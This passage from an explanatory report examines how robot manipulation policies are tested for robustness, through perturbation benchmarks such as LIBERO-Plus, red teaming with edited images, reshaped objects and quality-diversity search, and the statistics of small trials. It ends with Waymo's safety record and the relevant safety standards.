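Broader training clearly makes robots fail less often in new places. The experiments by Lin and colleagues and Shi and colleagues don't show whether it also improves a robot's estimate of its own uncertainty, because they measured task performance and not confidence. More varied data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but a policy trained on it can still be overconfident about what it hasn't learned. He and Xu describe pre-trained object detectors that, when the intended object was hidden, marked another object of the same category and remained highly confident.

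Domain randomization could make disagreement between models a worse estimate of uncertainty. Young proved that disagreement between networks trained on many related problems can vanish while uncertainty remains, and a randomized simulator provides such problems. Five policies trained on friction from 0.1 to 1.0 would all learn about the same gentle throw. They would agree almost perfectly on a floor of unknown friction, and the puck would stop half a metre short. BayesSim's distribution over friction would show this uncertainty, but the method only covers properties that the simulator includes.

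The three pre-training sets of Shi and colleagues would suit a direct test. Researchers could record the confidence of the model trained on each set before every attempt in the same new scenes, then compare its AUROC and Brier score with those of a constant prediction for that model. If the model trained on the most varied set failed less often but predicted its failures no better, more varied data would not remove the need for a separate failure detector.

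## Testing robots under varied conditions

LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used for many of the results so far, tests a policy in the same scenes that its demonstrations came from. The objects start in slightly different places, but the camera, lighting, table and wording stay the same, so a policy can score well just by learning where things usually are. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) describes a model that succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on LIBERO but only 82.5% on the same tasks with changes to conditions such as the camera and layout.

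Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built that changed version of the benchmark to examine how policies had been getting their high scores, and found weaknesses that don't lower scores on ordinary LIBERO. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, a blank instruction, its success rate on one suite of tasks hardly changed, so it must have been relying on the scene alone. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the robot still tended to go for the original object. Several policies coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target was in a new position.

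### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 variants of LIBERO's 40 tasks, and each variant changes one of seven things. For example, the camera may be up to twice as far from the scene, or the instruction may be longer and more conversational. Under the standard rules, a policy trains only on the original demonstrations and attempts each variant once.

The table shows the success rates of three VLAs. The OpenVLA-OFT results come from Fei and colleagues, and the others come from *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Liang, Luo and colleagues' own model had the highest overall score in their November 2026 comparison. *DIVA* (2026) gives the number of variants of each kind.

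| Change | Variants | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LIBERO) | – | 97.1% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Camera position | 1,599 | 56.4% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 31.9% | 73.6% | 93.0% |
| Wording | 1,537 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 95.5% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 88.7% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Background | 1,076 | 93.3% | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 95.9% |
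| Object layout | 1,525 | 74.2% | 84.5% | 90.2% |
| All changes | 10,030 | 69.6% | 84.4% | 94.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT had the best overall score in 2025 among policies that had not trained on such variants. In about a year, the lowest failure rate fell from 30% to 5%, while ordinary LIBERO scores had little room to improve. Ordinary scores are also a poor guide for choosing between policies. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six models on six of the seven kinds of change, and the most robust model ranked below several others on ordinary LIBERO.

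A real kitchen differs from the training scenes in many ways at once, so testing one change at a time makes policies look more robust than they are. Suppose a new camera position alone cuts success from 100% to 80%, and dimmer light alone cuts it to 70%. If the two effects were independent, a robot facing both would succeed 56% of the time. When Fei and colleagues combined pairs of changes, OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than independence would predict.

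LIBERO-Pro, a related benchmark, makes larger changes to positions and goals. CogACT2 succeeded in 98.9% of attempts with reworded instructions, but in only 32.7% when objects were in new places and 33.5% when the task itself changed. A policy can do much better when a language model supervises it. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in which GPT-6 Astra plans the task and calls a VLA to carry out parts of it. In tests with moved objects and changed goals, the VLA alone succeeded 50.0% of the time, an existing agent 92.6% and the paper's new agent 96.5%. Both agents had notes from earlier practice on the original tasks, and the new one could also consult a recorded demonstration, so the tasks were not entirely unfamiliar.

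Scores from different papers can be hard to compare even on the same benchmark. On changed tasks, π0.5 scores 25.3% in the table by Liang and colleagues but averages about 1% in the one by Bao and colleagues, who follow a different test protocol.

Developers can also train for a fixed benchmark. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful attempts in varied scenes, which raised its overall score from 68% to about 80%. Success rose from 56% to 93% when the camera was changed, but only from 22% to 30% when the starting pose was changed. A fixed benchmark also covers only the changes its designers thought of, and a given policy may be weak against others.

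### Forecasting failures from edited images

Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. With a robot, this usually requires setting up each new condition and running many attempts. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) try to forecast the results from edited photographs instead. They tested two diffusion policies that had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations to grasp objects on a pink table. Each succeeded in about 65% of attempts under ordinary conditions.

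Their method has four steps:

1. **Edit the images.** An image generator changes recorded camera images according to a written instruction, such as "add a person close to the table". It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all. The researchers used 100 edited images for each condition, all showing the start of an attempt.
2. **Measure how unfamiliar they are.** Like some failure detectors, the software compares the policy's internal features for each edited image with those for training images. The score is the average distance to the 5 or 10 most similar ones.
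3. **Forecast the success rate.** A conformal threshold is set so that the share of ordinary images above it matches the policy's ordinary failure rate, here about 35%. The forecast for a new condition is then

   predicted success = 1 − (share of edited images above the threshold)

If 90 of the 100 images with a raised table are above the threshold, the forecast is 10%. To check the forecasts on the robot, the researchers physically set up 12 conditions and ran each policy at least 20 times in each, for more than 500 attempts in total. The conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height.

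For one policy, the method correctly predicted that changing the table height by a few centimetres would lower the success rate far more than having a person near the table. The success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% at the new height and stayed roughly the same with a person nearby.

The forecasts differed from the measured success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Chance can shift a success rate measured in 20 attempts by about 9 points on average, so the first error is close to the smallest this test could show, and the second is clearly larger. The correlations between the predicted and actual rankings of the conditions were 0.8 and 0.7. With only 12 conditions, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.7 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

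Better image editing might not help much. When Majumdar and colleagues applied the detector to real photographs of the changed conditions, the average errors were 20 and 21 points. They had only about 20 photographs per condition, which made those forecasts noisier, but the result fits earlier evidence that unfamiliar images are only a rough sign of failure. The method also can't detect changes that don't appear in the images, such as a heavier object.

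The forecasts led to useful training data. Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts for one policy: blue light, a blue table and a changed table height. Retraining the policy on the old and new data together multiplied success by two to seven in those conditions, and by two to five under other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no new demonstrations. They didn't compare this with retraining on the same number of demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the forecasts and how much from more varied data.

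### Reshaping objects until a policy fails

A change in an object's shape can also make a policy fail. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a digital model of an object the policy handles well, such as a USB plug. A person or a vision-language model marks some points on its surface to move and others to keep fixed. The software then shifts the movable points, bends the surface smoothly to match and runs the policy on the new shape in simulation. It keeps the shapes that cause the most failures, alters them slightly and repeats the process.

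In simulated tests on 22 household objects, the search cut a grasping system's success rate by 76% on average. When the points could move only slightly, the search still cut it by 58%. The researchers then 3D-printed some of the shapes and tried them on real robot arms.

| Object | Attempts per shape | Original shape | Altered shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first alteration | 40 | 90% | 22.5% |
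| Plug, second alteration | 40 | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 20 | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 20 | 90% | 35% |

These failures are real, but the rates aren't estimates of how often the robot would fail in a factory, because the software selected for difficult shapes. Such an estimate would require knowing how often those shapes turn up in the factory.

Goel and colleagues retrained the plug policy in simulation, once for each altered plug. On the real robot, success rose from 22.5% to 90% on the first and from 55% to 82.5% on the second. They tested each retrained policy on the same altered shape it had trained on, so the results show that engineers can fix a known weakness, but not that the policy would do better on other unfamiliar plugs. They also report no loss on the original plug, where one retrained policy succeeded in 34 of 40 attempts, compared with 36 of 40 before retraining.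 Chance could easily explain that difference, but 40 attempts are too few to rule out a real loss of ten points.

### Searching for many kinds of failure

A search for only the worst case may keep finding the same weakness. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a quality-diversity algorithm, like the one that built the six-legged robot's repertoire of gaits, to collect different failures. The system, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that describe a simulated scene, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the light. If a change breaks the task, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, the software makes the smallest correction that restores the task.

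The policy attempts each scene four times. Q-DEG sorts scenes into a grid by the policy's internal features at the start of an attempt, so scenes that the policy represents differently belong in different cells. It favours scenes with a high failure rate and scenes from cells where it has found few failures. It gives no credit to scenes in which all four attempts fail, because they may be impossible and provide no success to learn from.

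Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with two simpler methods: making random changes close to the ordinary scene, and searching only for the highest failure rate. Each method had 3,200 attempts. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied for all three VLAs tested, and with π0.5, the hardest to make fail, it also found the most scenes that caused failures. The search for the highest failure rate tended to cluster around a few scenes. Random changes across the whole allowed range also worked badly, and with π0-FAST they produced no scenes in which the policy sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded.

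The researchers then retrained each VLA on its own successful attempts in the difficult scenes, mixed with some of the original data. They kept a fifth of each method's scenes for testing. The table shows the results for π0.5.

| Tested on | Before retraining | Retrained on random changes | Retrained on worst-case search | Retrained on Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 98% | 86% | 94% | 96% |
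| Scenes from random changes | 77% | 78% | 83% | 88% |
| Scenes from worst-case search | 55% | 49% | 69% | 58% |
| Scenes from Q-DEG | 38% | 62% | 70% | 82% |

Q-DEG's largest gain, from 38% to 82%, was on scenes from its own search, which resemble its training scenes. The gain from 77% to 88% on randomly changed scenes is therefore better evidence of general robustness. On scenes from the worst-case search, the gain was only three percentage points.

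The benefit also depended on the model. Retraining on Q-DEG's scenes raised OpenVLA-OFT's success by 22 to 30 percentage points on the three sets of difficult scenes. For π0-FAST, success on Q-DEG's own scenes rose only from 55% to 56%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 97% to 90%. A company that mostly needs the ordinary tasks might reasonably reject the retrained π0-FAST. Zhao and colleagues also report better results on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per policy and task.

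### What small trials can show

Real-robot tests often consist of 10 to 50 attempts, too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Each row of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate in a test where 80% of attempts succeeded.

| Successes | True success rate could be |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 32 of 40 | 64% to 91% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
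| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Small trials can still reveal large effects. The drop from 16 successes in 20 attempts to 6 in 20 with the mustard bottle is very unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences between policies are much harder to establish. In *CIALLO* (2026), a new policy averaged 76.7% over six real-robot tasks, compared with 70.0% for π0, with 20 attempts per policy and task. The margin of error on that difference is about nine points, so the trial doesn't show which policy is better. It takes about 200 attempts with each policy to reliably distinguish an 80% success rate from a 90% one.

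A run without failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that fails on 6% of attempts has about a 4.5% chance of completing 50 attempts without a failure. Fifty attempts without a failure therefore rule out failure rates of 6% or more at the usual 95% confidence level, but not a rate of 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure, or about 470 with one failure. A robot that fails once in 200 attempts on average meets this target, but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure.

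Few robot studies make close to 300 attempts under any one condition. The real-robot trials of edited images, reshaped objects and Q-DEG used about 20 to 40 attempts per policy and condition. Even the 10,000 real attempts by Jin and colleagues would be enough to test only 33 combinations of policy and condition 300 times each. At two minutes per attempt, 300 attempts for each of seven kinds of change would take 70 hours, and engineers would have to repeat the tests whenever they retrained the policy. The attempts also need to be independent and typical of later use, so 300 successes with one cup in one kitchen are weak evidence of how well the robot would work in other kitchens.

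Simulation makes it practical to test robots on large samples. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared a modified π0.5 with the standard one on the same 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. The modified model scored 1.8 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). That interval applies only to the simulated variants and doesn't show what caused the gain. The modified model had also adapted to LIBERO-Plus, which could account for some of the difference.

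A model can also start failing tasks it used to solve even as its average score rises. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a language model that plans a robot's actions, first on recorded examples and then by trial and error. The second stage raised the model's LIBERO-Plus score from 66.7% to 72.2%. The model then solved 1,547 variants it had previously failed, but failed 999 it had previously solved. Each version attempted each variant only once, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. Still, a customer whose work resembles the newly failed variants could be worse off after the upgrade.

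### Driverless cars and the limits of an average

There is far more real-world evidence on driverless cars than on household robots. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If the comparison is fair, Waymo cars were in about 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same miles.

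On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

The two findings are compatible. An average over 270 million miles weights each situation by how often the cars meet it. If one kind of closure comes up once every million miles, the record contains about 270 examples, fewer than the 300 attempts without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 1%. The cars could handle all of them badly without changing the average much. Waymo also says the freeway incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so a count of injury crashes wouldn't include them.

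Waymo's record is good evidence of how its cars perform in the mix of roads, traffic and weather they drove through. It can support a forecast for next month if the routes and software stay much the same. It can't show that the cars are safe in a new city with heavy snow, or that they will recognise a road layout they have rarely met. For that, Waymo would need results for each condition, including how often its cars met it, and tests of situations too rare or dangerous to wait for on public roads.

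### What safety standards ask for

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is inadequate, such as a camera system that misreads a scene. It distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones and calls for evidence that the remaining risk from both is acceptably low. Producing that evidence requires varied testing, but the standard sets no universal number of miles or trials.

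ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Its published scope includes unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs from an AI component but doesn't mention uncertainty estimates. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. UL describes the standard as technology-neutral, so developers could include uncertainty estimates in that evidence but wouldn't have to.

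The main standards for robots focus on physical safety. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers the safe design of industrial robots, measures to reduce risk and the information users need. ISO 13482 (2014), for personal care robots, is more relevant to uncertainty because it addresses wrong decisions by autonomous robots. It allows manufacturers to reduce the risk by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm from wrong ones. A manufacturer could therefore use a slow, padded arm instead of one that estimates its own uncertainty.
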